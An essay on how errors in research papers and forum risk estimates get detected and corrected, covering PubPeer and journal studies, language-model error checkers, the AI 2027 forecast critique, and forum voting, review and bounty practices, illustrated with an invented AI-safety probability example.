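Outside Wikipedia, researchers have mostly studied real errors, and nobody knows how many of those there are in total. Their studies are therefore more useful for learning what happens after a reader complains than for estimating how often readers find errors.

In 2012 Paul Brookes ran an anonymous blog about suspicious data in biology papers. When legal threats forced him to close it in January 2013, he had written about 274 papers and had 223 more that he had not publicised. Informants said they had told journals or institutions about both groups. *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* (Brookes, 2014) reports that by the end of 2013, journals had corrected or retracted 23% of the publicised papers but only 3.1% of the others. The comparison was not randomised. The unpublicised papers tended to be older, and many of the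 complaints about them had arrived later, which left journals less time to act. But the sevenfold difference is large enough that publicity probably explains some of it.

PubPeer is a website where anyone can comment on a published paper, anonymously if they wish. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, writing as deevybee (2026), examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. She found that 58% had attracted PubPeer comments before that, compared with the 10% to 20% she had expected.

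Bishop's 58% may overstate the detection rate, meaning the share of flawed papers that receive public comments. Bishop started with papers that journals had acted on, and journals seem more likely to act after a public complaint. If 2,000 papers deserved correction and 300 of them had public comments, the detection rate would be 15%. At Brookes's rates, journals would act on 69 of those 300 and 53 of the other 1,700, so 57% of the 122 papers they acted on would have had earlier comments. Bishop's figure is therefore compatible with a detection rate as low as 15%, though the example doesn't establish PubPeer's actual rate, because Brookes studied different papers and counted corrections as well as retractions.

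Bishop also found that the ten most active commenters with identifiable names or pseudonyms made the first comment on 27% of the 800 papers. Thousands of people may have read those papers, but detection often depended on whether one of a few enthusiasts happened to look.

Journals may not act even when a comment is justified. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, classified the PubPeer comments on 17,244 papers. Commenters reported errors or misconduct in about 14,300 of them, and journals published a correction, warning or retraction for 21.5% of those. The rates for honest errors (21.1%) and flawed methods (19.2%) were similar. Some of the complaints may have been wrong, and most were about manipulated images or data. Only about 9% of the papers drew complaints about flawed methods or honest mistakes, the categories closest to an error in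 a risk estimate.

Comments on biology and medical preprints look more like forum replies. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* examined 1,482 comments, of which 1,317 came from people other than the authors. Just over half of those contained a criticism, correction or suggestion. Comments averaged 99 words, about a fifth the length of a typical referee's report. The researchers did not check whether the authors changed anything in response, and looked only at preprints with at least one comment.

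### How authors answer criticism

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, found that 123 of 330 leading journals offered no way to publish a criticism of an article. Many of the others limited the length of criticisms or the time allowed for submitting them. The strictest length limit was 175 words, and the strictest time limit was two weeks from publication. Only two of the 15 mathematics journals accepted criticism.

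The researchers then took 2,066 articles from the journals that did accept critiques. Only 39 of them (1.9%) had a link to a published critique. Those 39 had 58 critiques in total, and the authors replied to 44. In 41 of the replies, they said their conclusions were unchanged. Two critiques led to a correction.

The authors kept their conclusions 41 times out of 44. They may often have been right to do so, since many critiques concerned interpretation, and a paper can have a real weakness without its conclusion being false. But it is unlikely that impartial authors would have kept their conclusions that often. People who report an error apply a different standard from those who must admit it.

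The *BMJ* has long let readers respond to papers on its website. Between October 2005 and September 2007, 105 of 350 research papers in the journal drew a criticism that could have invalidated the study or made it less reliable. The authors replied in 47 of these cases (45%), and were no more likely to reply when the criticism was severe. The critics judged the replies much more harshly than two of the journal's editors did.

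That 30% is far above Hardwicke's 1.9%, perhaps partly because the *BMJ* made it easy to comment. But the two studies used different definitions, and medical journals publish more criticism than most (13% of clinical medicine articles in Hardwicke's sample had a linked critique). *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* reports that journals with more ways for readers to comment also retracted more papers. Readers may find errors that referees miss, but such journals might also be more willing to retract.

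Public replies can also add new mistakes. *COMPare* sent journals letters about 58 clinical trials that had not properly reported their planned outcomes. Two journals rejected all the letters they received. When other journals published letters, the trial authors often replied at length, but in many replies they made inaccurate statements or misunderstood what correct reporting required. *COMPare* sent further letters to correct these errors, but journals published only two.

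An author on a forum faces similar temptations, but critics don't need permission to publish their objections there. In their comment threads, Bates and Sanders conceded several points that would have changed their headline figures, but did not change the figures. Getting authors to act on objections seems to be a problem in both settings.

### Language models as error checkers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker from the language model GPT-5. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and another tried to remove false alarms. They ran the checker on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at two AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

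The researchers checked 316 of the checker's flags by hand, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false alarms. They judged about a third of the confirmed mistakes serious enough to affect results or confuse readers. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics and formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

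From these figures, we can estimate how many mistakes a published paper contains:

4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This estimate is rough, because the researchers took the 316 flags from papers with at least one potentially serious mistake, and the planted mistakes may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones. Still, it suggests that reviewers at respected venues routinely miss several errors in a paper, most of them minor.

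The tests behind the checker's 60% and the *BMJ* reviewers' 25% to 33% were too different to show that the model is twice as good. Godlee and Schroter planted weaknesses in medical studies, while Bianchi and colleagues planted objective mistakes in AI papers and told the model to look for such mistakes. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) is a larger test for language models, with 713 planted errors that each undermine an important claim in a paper.

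Asking a model only whether a paper contains errors is much less useful. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) put that question to three openly released models about articles from eight journals. Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The choice of model affected the answer far more than the choice of journal. Those answers could be mostly true, since the GPT-5 checker also found something in nearly every paper. But an answer that is almost always yes does little to help readers decide which papers to distrust. They need a specific mistake and its location, which a person can then confirm or reject.

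If the GPT-5 checker's rates applied to a risk estimate with ten objective errors, it would find six and raise about one false alarm. People would have to find the other four. They would also have to judge the comparison groups and assumptions, since the researchers told the checker to ignore experimental design choices. Newer models are considerably stronger than GPT-5, so these rates are probably out of date.

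AI error-checking tools should help both journal and forum review. A journal can run one on every submission, which leaves referees more time for the questions that need judgement. On a forum, a single reader can run one on a post that nobody else would have checked. But if 50 readers paste the post into the same model, their checks are not independent, and they will mostly find and miss the same errors and repeat the same false alarms to the author. People still have to confirm what the tool reports. The Signpost described a trial in which experienced Wikipedia editors used an AI system that suggested possible contradictions and gave evidence for them. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies than they did without it in the same amount of time.

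### Why a hundred readers can miss an error

Open review can catch an error that each reader is unlikely to notice, because there may be many readers. If each of 100 people independently has a 2% chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Suppose instead that none of the readers can spot half of the errors, perhaps because nobody knows the relevant statistics, and that each reader has a 4% chance of spotting any of the others. A reader's average chance of spotting an error is still 2%, but the 100 readers will find 98% of the errors they can spot and none of the rest, which is 49% of all errors.

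| Readers | Each error has a 2% chance per reader | Half have a 4% chance, half are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

With ten readers, the detection rates in the two cases are almost the same, so a small test could not distinguish them. With 1,000 readers, the rate in the first case is twice that in the second. In the second case, going from 100 to 1,000 readers raises the rate by less than one percentage point. Adding one outsider with a 30% chance of spotting each error that is invisible to the original 100 readers would raise it from 49% to 64%.

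Many readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum have read the same essays and learned the same ways of thinking about probability. That helps them spot a failure to condition on earlier stages, a mistake they have a name for. It may not help them spot a misread spreadsheet column, like the one in Armstrong and Sotala's paper that went unnoticed for about four years. Most of the people who saw drafts of *AI 2027* apparently never read the description of its forecasting model, so they had no chance of finding the model's faults. In the calculation above, "reader" therefore has to mean someone who looks at the part containing the error.

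Readers can also influence one another. In 2012 the blogger gwern tested whether a mindlessly positive or negative first comment changed the karma of LessWrong posts (*LW anchoring experiment*). The comment seemed to have a fairly large effect, but the data did not fit the assumptions of the statistical test, so there may have been no effect. If early comments do influence later readers, those readers' judgements are not fully independent.

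Famous posts also get more attention. Suppose two posts each contain one error, and each of 200 readers has a 2% chance of noticing the error in the post they read. If 100 people read each post, each error has an 87% chance of being found. If 190 read the famous post and ten read the obscure one, the chances are 98% and 18%, for an average of 58%. The extra readers add little to the chance of finding the famous post's error. They are at least checking estimates that people are likely to repeat, but an obscure estimate can become influential later, after its comment thread has gone quiet.

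People may look harder for errors in arguments whose conclusions they dislike. Suppose each of 100 readers has a 4% chance of spotting an error in an unwelcome argument and a 1% chance in a welcome one. Together they would find 98% of the errors in the unwelcome arguments and 63% of those in the welcome ones. If each side started with 100 errors, 2 would remain in the unwelcome arguments and 37 in the welcome ones. Even if every correction was valid, the arguments that remain would favour what the readers already believed.

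No study seems to have measured how strong this tendency is on the forums where people discuss AI risk. Bates's estimate of 1.6% and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4% both contradicted many readers' views and drew long, detailed criticism. Testing whether the conclusions were the reason would require comparing that criticism with the criticism of equally flawed essays that reached alarming conclusions. Formal reviewers can have the same bias, particularly if an editor picks them from a single school of thought.

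Two people who check a document separately can roughly estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds ten errors, the second finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second person found four of the first person's ten, which suggests that the second person catches about 40% of errors. If eight errors are 40% of the total, there are about 20. Together the two have found 14, so about six remain. This works only if they check independently and the errors are about equally easy to see. If they share blind spots, their lists will overlap more, and they will underestimate how many errors remain.

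### What threads and referees each do better

The clearest measured difference between reviewers and readers is how often they check a paper at all. In 2021, 99.7% of the NeurIPS submissions still under consideration had at least three reviews by the time authors saw them. After publication, only 1.9% of the articles in Hardwicke's sample drew a critique that the journal linked to. Forum posts may draw critiques more often than that, but no one is obliged to review them.

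Threads can respond faster than journal letters. Half of the critical letters in Hardwicke's sample appeared more than 133 days after the article, while a forum reply can appear within minutes. Half of the errors caught on Wikipedia were caught within about two and a half hours. Speed is valuable if people are about to act on a number, but quick replies are more likely to catch errors that a reader can see quickly. titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model took about two months to appear.

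Public data allow deeper checks. Of the 58 critiques in Hardwicke's study, 51 contained no new data or analysis, perhaps because few of the original articles had shared their data. By contrast, a commenter asked Bates to multiply each respondent's answers separately, and the result appeared in the same thread. A referee can also ask for a new calculation, but other readers often never see the request or the answer. Threads can also draw in people with skills that an editor might not think to look for. Nobody has measured how often either advantage exposes an error that a referee would have missed.

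An editor can look for the outsider who would raise detection from 49% to 64%, and can choose someone who would never visit the forum. How often editors find such a person is unknown. Editors can also delay a paper until its authors deal with an objection, as NeurIPS did with two papers it accepted conditionally. Forum commenters can't stop a post from going up, and by the time they find an error, thousands of people may have seen the headline.

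None of these studies gave the same flawed document to both invited reviewers and an open thread, so they can't show which would find more of its errors. A forum could run that experiment by having an organiser plant errors in several authors' unpublished estimates, with their agreement. The organiser would send every draft to three paid reviewers and post it publicly for a week, with neither group able to see the other's comments. Afterwards the authors would publish the list of planted errors and restore the correct figures. Each draft would need a prominent warning that it contained deliberate mistakes, so that nobody quoted them, and the warning would probably make both groups read more carefully than usual.

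## How authors, critics and forum hosts get errors fixed

An author can accept an objection and still leave the error in place, as Sanders and Bates did with their headline figures. Nobody seems to have tested ways to prevent this in a controlled trial, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

In an invented example, Ines works for a company whose AI system is supposed to refuse dangerous requests. A request causes harm only if an automatic filter and a human reviewer both miss it and an emergency shutdown then fails. Ines tests the filter and the reviewer on the same 200 dangerous requests, and each misses 20% of them. She guesses that the shutdown fails half the time, multiplies 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, and publishes a post called "Dangerous requests have a 2% chance of causing harm".

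### What authors can do

Ines should publish her spreadsheet with the post, because readers need it to check her numbers. Open data let Grace catch the misread column, but only after about four years, so releasing data does not mean that anyone will look. An author who can't release survey answers for privacy reasons can still run the tests that readers ask for, as Bates did.

An author should also write out the equation and name any average she uses. Lifland and Jurkovic described their growth curve only in words, which hid the fact that it reaches infinity, and Bates had to add "of odds" to "geometric mean" after readers misunderstood it. An equation in the text can still differ from the one in the code, so it helps to point to the line of code or spreadsheet cell that produces the headline result.

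Ines should write next to each probability what it is conditional on. If she had written "the reviewer misses the request, given that the filter has missed it", she might have noticed that her 20% came from all 200 requests. Writing the condition doesn't help if the author then estimates something else, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did with their derailment stages.

Readers also need to know which inputs are guesses. Lifland hadn't considered putting a prominent warning on the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, perhaps because he thought it was obvious that such forecasts rely on intuition. When a critic raised the subject, he was reluctant to add one in case people dismissed the forecast as useless, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. A graph at the top of the forecast showed three sets of predictions, including one from FutureSearch with a median of 2032. This gave careful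 readers some idea of how much the forecast depended on judgement, but a sentence saying so would have been clearer.

Readers can just as easily misjudge what a calculation was for. One commenter found that most people outside AI research were very surprised to learn that the *AI 2027* story had not come out of the forecasting model. Habryka, who helped build the website, compared the model to a rough estimate in the middle of a blog post that checks the idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo thought this undersold the model. He said the team had worked on the story and the research in parallel for months, and would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Since the people involved described the model's role differently, readers had little chance of working it out themselves.

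After publication, an author should keep a dated list of changes. Lifland apologised for updating the timelines forecast without announcing it. By then titotal had written most of the critique, and had to explain to readers which objections still applied. Ines's list might look like this:

| Date | Change | Reason | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | First version | | 2% |
| 10 March | Reviewer's miss rate now counts only requests that the filter missed | Error found by a commenter | 6% |
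| 24 March | Shutdown failure raised from 50% to 55% | New test | 6.6% |

The "Reason" column matters because a forecast can move for several reasons at once. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project said it planned to update its forecasts every quarter, and reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Regular updates give authors a convenient time to fix mistakes, but without a breakdown of the reasons for a change, readers may think a bug fix reflects new evidence about AI.

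Finally, Ines has to change the 2% in the title, the summary and every chart. An author who corrects only a footnote, or only replies in the comments, leaves most readers with the old number.

### What critics can do

A critic should start by reproducing the published figure. Someone who can't get 2% from Ines's spreadsheet may have misunderstood her method or opened the wrong version, and could raise a false alarm. Small differences don't matter if the model uses random draws, since two correct runs will seldom match exactly. Saving a copy of the criticised work also helps. titotal linked to an archived version of the *AI 2027* methodology, so readers could still check the critique after the page changed.

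The next step is to find the smallest example that shows the fault. An author can dismiss a general warning about dependence more easily than a case with five requests. In the thread on Bates's essay, a commenter showed that the mean could not be 1.6% with one multiplication of figures from the essay's chart. A small example fails if it leaves out something important. The first coin example in that thread failed because it averaged probabilities instead of odds.

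The critic should then recompute the headline figure, changing only the faulty step. This shows whether the error matters. If the critic also replaces other inputs, readers can't tell how much of the change comes from the correction and how much from the critic's own opinions.

Critics do well to show the author a draft before posting a long or damaging critique. titotal sent one to Lifland, who checked it for factual errors and promised several changes to the forecast's write-up. Some errors still got through. titotal had to withdraw an accusation, and a reader noticed that the critique called the starting time horizon a doubling time. An author might use the draft to delay publication, so the critic can set a deadline of a week or so. For a simple arithmetic slip, a public comment is usually quicker and kinder than exchanging drafts.

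Throughout, the critic should separate errors from disagreements. A comment on Ines's post could do all of this in under 250 words:

> I can reproduce your 2% from the 3 March spreadsheet (20% × 20% × 50%), but I think the second 20% is an error. It is the reviewer's miss rate for all 200 requests, and you need the rate for the 40 that the filter missed. The reviewer missed 24 of those, or 60%. To see why this matters, suppose there are five requests, and the filter and the reviewer both miss the same one. Each has a miss rate of 20%, and one request in five gets past both, but multiplying the rates would give one in 25. Changing the second 20% to 60% alone raises your total to 6%, so you'd need to change the title, the summary and the chart. Separately, I'd guess that the shutdown fails 70% of the time, which would make the total 8.4%, but you can reject that guess and still accept the correction.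 I also don't know whether real attackers would write requests like yours, so even a correct calculation could be far off. Thanks for looking at my draft on Tuesday. I've added the count of 40 that you asked for.

Ines can check the 24 and the 40 in a couple of minutes. She can also agree about the error without having to defend or give up her guess about the shutdown.

### Votes, reactions and edits

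A forum's design affects whether other people see the correction. In *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, Habryka argued that a single score favors arguments for what readers already believe, because many people upvote only what they agree with. With separate votes for approval and agreement, readers who prefer Ines's 2% can disagree with the correction and still give it karma, which keeps it near the top of the page.

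When LessWrong introduced separate karma and agreement votes, some users found that voting twice took too much thought, and one didn't know how to interpret a comment with +8 karma and −9 agreement. Another worried that people would click "disagree" instead of writing a reply. That would hurt error-checking, because an author can't tell from disagree votes which step is wrong.

An agreement total can also hide how divided voters are. If each vote counts once, a score of +2 could come from two people who agree, or from 30 who agree and 28 who don't. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, shows the ratio of agree to disagree votes instead. Neither figure helps much when a comment makes several claims. The comment on Ines's post contains a correction and a guess about the shutdown, and a reader who accepts only one of them can't express that with a single vote. One LessWrong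 user suggested posting each claim as a separate reply for people to vote on. Critics could do the same whenever they want to point out an error and also raise a disagreement.

LessWrong also has reactions, small icons with agreed meanings, including "Why? / Citation?", "Already addressed", "Weak Argument", "Nitpick" and "Oops!". The developers announced in *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts, though still just experimenting* that readers could attach a reaction to specific text in a comment. Ines could put "Changed My Mind (on this point)" on the paragraph about the reviewer without applying it to the shutdown paragraph. But no reaction on the list means "this calculation is wrong", so a reader who spots an arithmetic mistake still has to explain it in words.

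The best edits show what was changed. When Lifland changed his mind about titotal's critique, he said so in a note marked "edit" after the original sentence, so the replies to that sentence still made sense. Both forums also let people retract a comment, which crosses out the text but leaves it readable.

Forum hosts can leave outdated statements in their own announcements when they revise them. Tremlett and Francis (2026) put the date and version number of a July revision at the top of *EA Forum LLM-use policy* and told authors that they no longer had to disclose their use of AI. They noted that the rest was nearly identical to the earlier version, so a later paragraph still describes the forum as "enforcing disclosure of LLM use", and anyone who skips to it will learn the old rule.

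### Annual reviews

Most comments arrive while a post is new, so a forum needs to give people a reason to return to it. LessWrong holds an annual review in which users nominate older posts for about two weeks, write reviews for a month, and vote for two weeks on which posts were most valuable. The EA Forum borrowed the idea for a review of its first decade. One of its organisers argued in *Decade Review update posts need 1 review to advance* that reviews were essential because posts would otherwise be judged by their original karma. The reviews had made that organiser more sceptical of some posts. The EA Forum also encouraged authors to update their old posts during the review.

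An annual review covers only a small part of a forum. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, people wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. Users nominated 671 of them (14%), and 196 (4%) received at least one review and a positive vote total. Only 94 people wrote reviews. The announcement's author said that few of the reviews had influenced their own votes.

Users nominate posts they found valuable, so a flawed estimate that many people quoted but nobody liked could easily escape review. A host could address this by automatically adding the year's most-quoted risk estimates to the list of nominees and asking one reviewer to reproduce each headline number. The review would still come too late for people who had already acted on the number.

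### Bounties, bets and contests

Hosts and authors can also pay people to find errors. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error in its work. It offers at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind about an important forecast enough that the team would have written *AI 2027* substantially differently. It also offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

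When Lifland and Kokotajlo awarded titotal $500, they listed three mistakes: the misleading graph, the argument about release dates, and an inconsistency between the RE-Bench forecasts and the trend in time horizons. They had not looked closely at titotal's section on research speed-ups and thought they probably never would, because it mostly concerned an older version of the model. That section contained the backcast that later exposed the speed-up bug, so their list left out the most useful part of the critique. Anyone who runs a bounty should review old claims after a few months and pay more if one turns out to matter.

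There isn't much evidence that the money attracted the critique. titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027*, and cited its growing popularity as the reason for examining it. A flat fee favors errors that are easy to find. If critics get $100 per error, one that takes an hour to find pays $100 an hour, while one that takes 40 hours pays $2.50 an hour. Basing the payment on how much a correction changes the headline result would help, but it would give authors a reason to dispute the largest corrections, so someone else should decide the amount.

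The project already uses outside judges for bets. Kokotajlo and colleagues have bet one critic $100 on whether AI will become a superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and they named a judge in advance. In another bet, Jan Kulveit predicted that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet is worthwhile only for someone at least 89% sure (800 ÷ 900).

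A bet like this shows how confident a critic is, but not whether the model contains an error, because a faulty model can predict the right date. The team also worried that most of the bets people offered amounted to the same bet on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028.

When contest judges reward essays for changing their minds, as Open Philanthropy did, they may reward an essay that is persuasive because of an error. A contest to find errors should name the documents to be checked in advance, including some obscure ones, and reward corrections that a judge can reproduce.

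### AI-written text and AI checkers

LessWrong and the EA Forum both changed their rules on AI-written text in 2026. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, LessWrong authors must put text that a language model wrote or substantially revised into labelled blocks, even if a person edited it afterwards. The rule doesn't cover light editing or facts found with a model's help. A detection program automatically rejects posts that score too high, including those by established users. An earlier notice, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Under the newer rules, a new user's post is unlikely to be accepted if it is mostly AI blocks.

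The moderators' main argument is that a post is a kind of testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of something, the author shouldn't have to answer that a model wrote the sentence. They also warn that models often change a text's meaning while editing it, by adding qualifiers or swapping words. This could be serious in a risk estimate, because if a model removes the words "given that the filter has missed it", the author may not notice that the sentence now describes a different probability.

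Several users objected that the rule would affect careful writers. Neel Nanda often dictates a draft, has a model clean it up and then edits the result. He feared he would have to label several popular posts as AI output. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and had scored zero on the detector. This suggests that the moderators enforce the rule less strictly than it is written.

The EA Forum tried asking authors to disclose their use of AI, but some wrote unnecessary notices, while others passed off barely edited AI text as their own. Under the July revision, the detection program Pangram sorts each post into one of four categories, from no label to almost entirely AI-written. Tremlett and Francis expected it to miss some posts with small amounts of AI writing. Authors can dispute a label with the moderators. Comments get no label, so a reader can't assume that a person wrote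 an unlabelled correction.

In the discussion of the policy, Brad West argued that the forum had chosen the wrong criterion for labels, since someone could repeat a model's mistaken research in their own words and avoid one. Nick Laing replied that he wanted to know whether he was talking to a person, and that readers could judge the quality of the research for themselves. Both points are reasonable, but West's matters more for checking a number. LessWrong's rule exempts code, so an author can publish an AI-written forecasting program without labelling it. Authors should say who or what wrote the code and how they tested it.

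AI can also help authors look for errors before they post. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) introduced a free tool from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which builds software for estimation and forecasting. The tool can import a post from either forum and run separate checks on its facts, links, reasoning, forecasts and arithmetic. The forecast check compares a percentage in the post with a language model's own forecast, so it tests an input rather than a calculation. The maths check mostly handles simple arithmetic and does not always run where it would help.

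Gooen warned that the tool raised many false alarms and recommended it only for finding possible problems that a person would then check. Early users agreed. Aidan Kankyoku found that it had flagged a view he rejected later in the same post, and had wrongly marked as false the claim that there are more farmed shrimps than chickens. He looked through many of its flags and saw almost none that called for a change. Anthony DiGiovanni had similar complaints but found the tool somewhat useful for predicting how readers might misunderstand a draft.

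One possible cause is that RoastMyPost splits a post into chunks and checks most of them separately. If Ines defines her 20% in one chunk and multiplies it in another, the maths check may confirm that 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.02 and miss the mistake. The tool ran mainly on a 2025 model, and newer models should do better. An author using a newer model should give it the whole post and the data, and ask it to recompute each total, state what each probability is conditional on, and check that each average falls between the lowest and highest values averaged.

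### Whether a harsh title helps

Even a correct objection can draw complaints about its tone. Zvi thought titotal's critique of *AI 2027* was excellent, but he objected to the words "bad timeline models" in its title, which he saw as an attempt to lower the forecast's standing among people who would read no further. Habryka agreed that the title was crude. He thought the *AI 2027* team had tried to write something that would persuade people only if its claims were true, whereas anyone can call a forecast bad, whether or not it is.

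Nanda defended titotal, arguing that the post was mainly for other readers because the discussion with the forecasters had already taken place in private. Nanda added that many people see only the title, and titotal wanted them to know a prestigious model did not deserve its reputation. Another commenter accused Zvi of a double standard, because *AI 2027* had used gripping storytelling and a media campaign to raise the status of its own ideas.

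Someone then suggested a more specific title, such as one calling the graphs made up and unjustified. Readers would then at least have known what the complaint was. But the graphs were only a small part of the critique, and no short title could have covered all its objections. The commenter who had accused Zvi came to support a norm against titles that attack something's status, but worried that it could discourage outsiders from criticising.

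The harsh title did not prevent a correction in this case, though the forecasters' earlier messages with titotal may have mattered more. When there is one main fault, a critic who wants it fixed should still name it in the title. Ines's readers would learn the correction from the title "The 2% should be 6%" even if they never opened the post, but not from "Ines's bad safety estimate".

Other people's headlines can also distort a critique. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to titotal's post under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" and took it as evidence that such work needs traditional peer review. Zvi replied that this kind of public criticism was the peer review, and that it was working. The episode shows that public criticism can find errors, but not that a journal would have missed them.

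### Whether critics owe a better model

Lifland and Kokotajlo believed theirs was the best timelines model available and challenged others to improve on it. They said that publishing a "least bad" model lets readers see where the forecast comes from and lets others criticise it or build on it. titotal's critique is good evidence for this, since nobody could have found the bug if the forecast had been a private hunch.

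A LessWrong commenter replied that a forecast doesn't become reliable because other forecasts are worse. If its authors choose both the curve and the inputs by intuition, the graph is evidence of their intuition, not of a trend in the data. Zvi agreed that a model has to meet some minimum standard, not just be the least bad, but he thought this one met it.

On the EA Forum, another commenter gave two examples of models that may have been worse than nothing. The economist Paul Samuelson forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. A widely quoted paper on government debt, used to justify spending cuts in Europe, contained a spreadsheet average that covered only 15 of about 20 countries. The debt paper also shows why critics need not supply a replacement model, since nobody needed a better theory of debt to see that the average left out some countries.

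Asking a critic for an alternative makes more sense when the critic also gives advice, as titotal did by recommending plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. One reader asked how likely titotal thought AGI was by 2030, because it is hard to choose a robust plan without a rough idea of what might happen. Another blogger pointed out that carrying on as normal is also a bet about the future, and that the best career for someone who expects AGI in three years may be a poor choice if it takes 30.

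A critic who finds an error should demonstrate it clearly and, where possible, recompute the figure. They don't need to offer a forecast unless they tell people how to live, in which case they should give at least a rough range of probabilities and be as open about its weaknesses as they want the author to be.

Authors can justify publishing the least bad model available if they mark which inputs are guesses and show how much other reasonable guesses would change the answer. One EA Forum user asked whether rigour mattered, given that any viral warning about AI might help. It does, because readers use these numbers to choose between plans, and people who later learn that a warning exaggerated its evidence may ignore the next one.

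### Reaching people who saw only the headline

Many people have usually seen a claim before anyone corrects it. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and a video about it had millions of views before titotal published a critique.

Suppose 10,000 people see Ines's 2% in the first week, and another 1,000 arrive after she corrects it to 6%. If she only edits the post, and 3% of the early readers come back, 1,300 of the 11,000 readers (about 12%) will see the correction. If she also announces the correction wherever she announced the original, and reaches 40% of the early readers, 5,000 (about 45%) will see it. These invented percentages illustrate why editing the post is not enough when most of its audience has already left.

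Ines should put "corrected from 2%" in the title for a while, so returning readers notice. She should send the new figure to anyone she knows has quoted the old one and update every copy, including cross-posts, PDFs and automatic summaries. Charts need particular care because people share them without the post. If she prints the date and version inside the image, anyone who finds an old copy can tell it may be out of date.

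Critics can help by searching for the old number and replying where people repeat it. They should link to the correction and say how much the number changed, since a bare "this has been debunked" could make people reject parts of the estimate that were right.

### Has the thread settled the point?

A reader who arrives late can use these questions to judge a thread:

1. What exactly is in dispute? Write it in one sentence and decide whether it concerns a step in the calculation, an input or the conclusion.
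2. Did anyone reproduce the original number?
3. Is there an example, a count or a rerun that a stranger could check? If so, check it. Karma and agreement votes are no substitute.
4. Did the author answer this objection, or a different one?
5. Did anyone argue against the correction, and did the critic have a good answer?
6. Did someone recompute the headline after changing only the faulty step?
7. Did a later comment, an edit or the thread under a cross-posted copy change the answer?
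8. Do the title, summary and charts now match the correction?
9. Which parts of the estimate did nobody discuss?

If the calculation holds up under questions 2 to 7, commenters have established the error, even if the author never replies. Question 8 is about whether the correction was adopted, and a "no" means the published number is still wrong. Commenters can seldom settle a dispute about an input without new data, but they can show how much the answer depends on it.

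Readers of Ines's thread can confirm that the reviewer missed 24 of the 40 requests, so the 2% is wrong, but they can't check whether the shutdown fails 50% or 70% of the time. The corrected 6% could also be a poor guide to the danger if nobody asked whether 200 requests written by one employee resemble real attacks.
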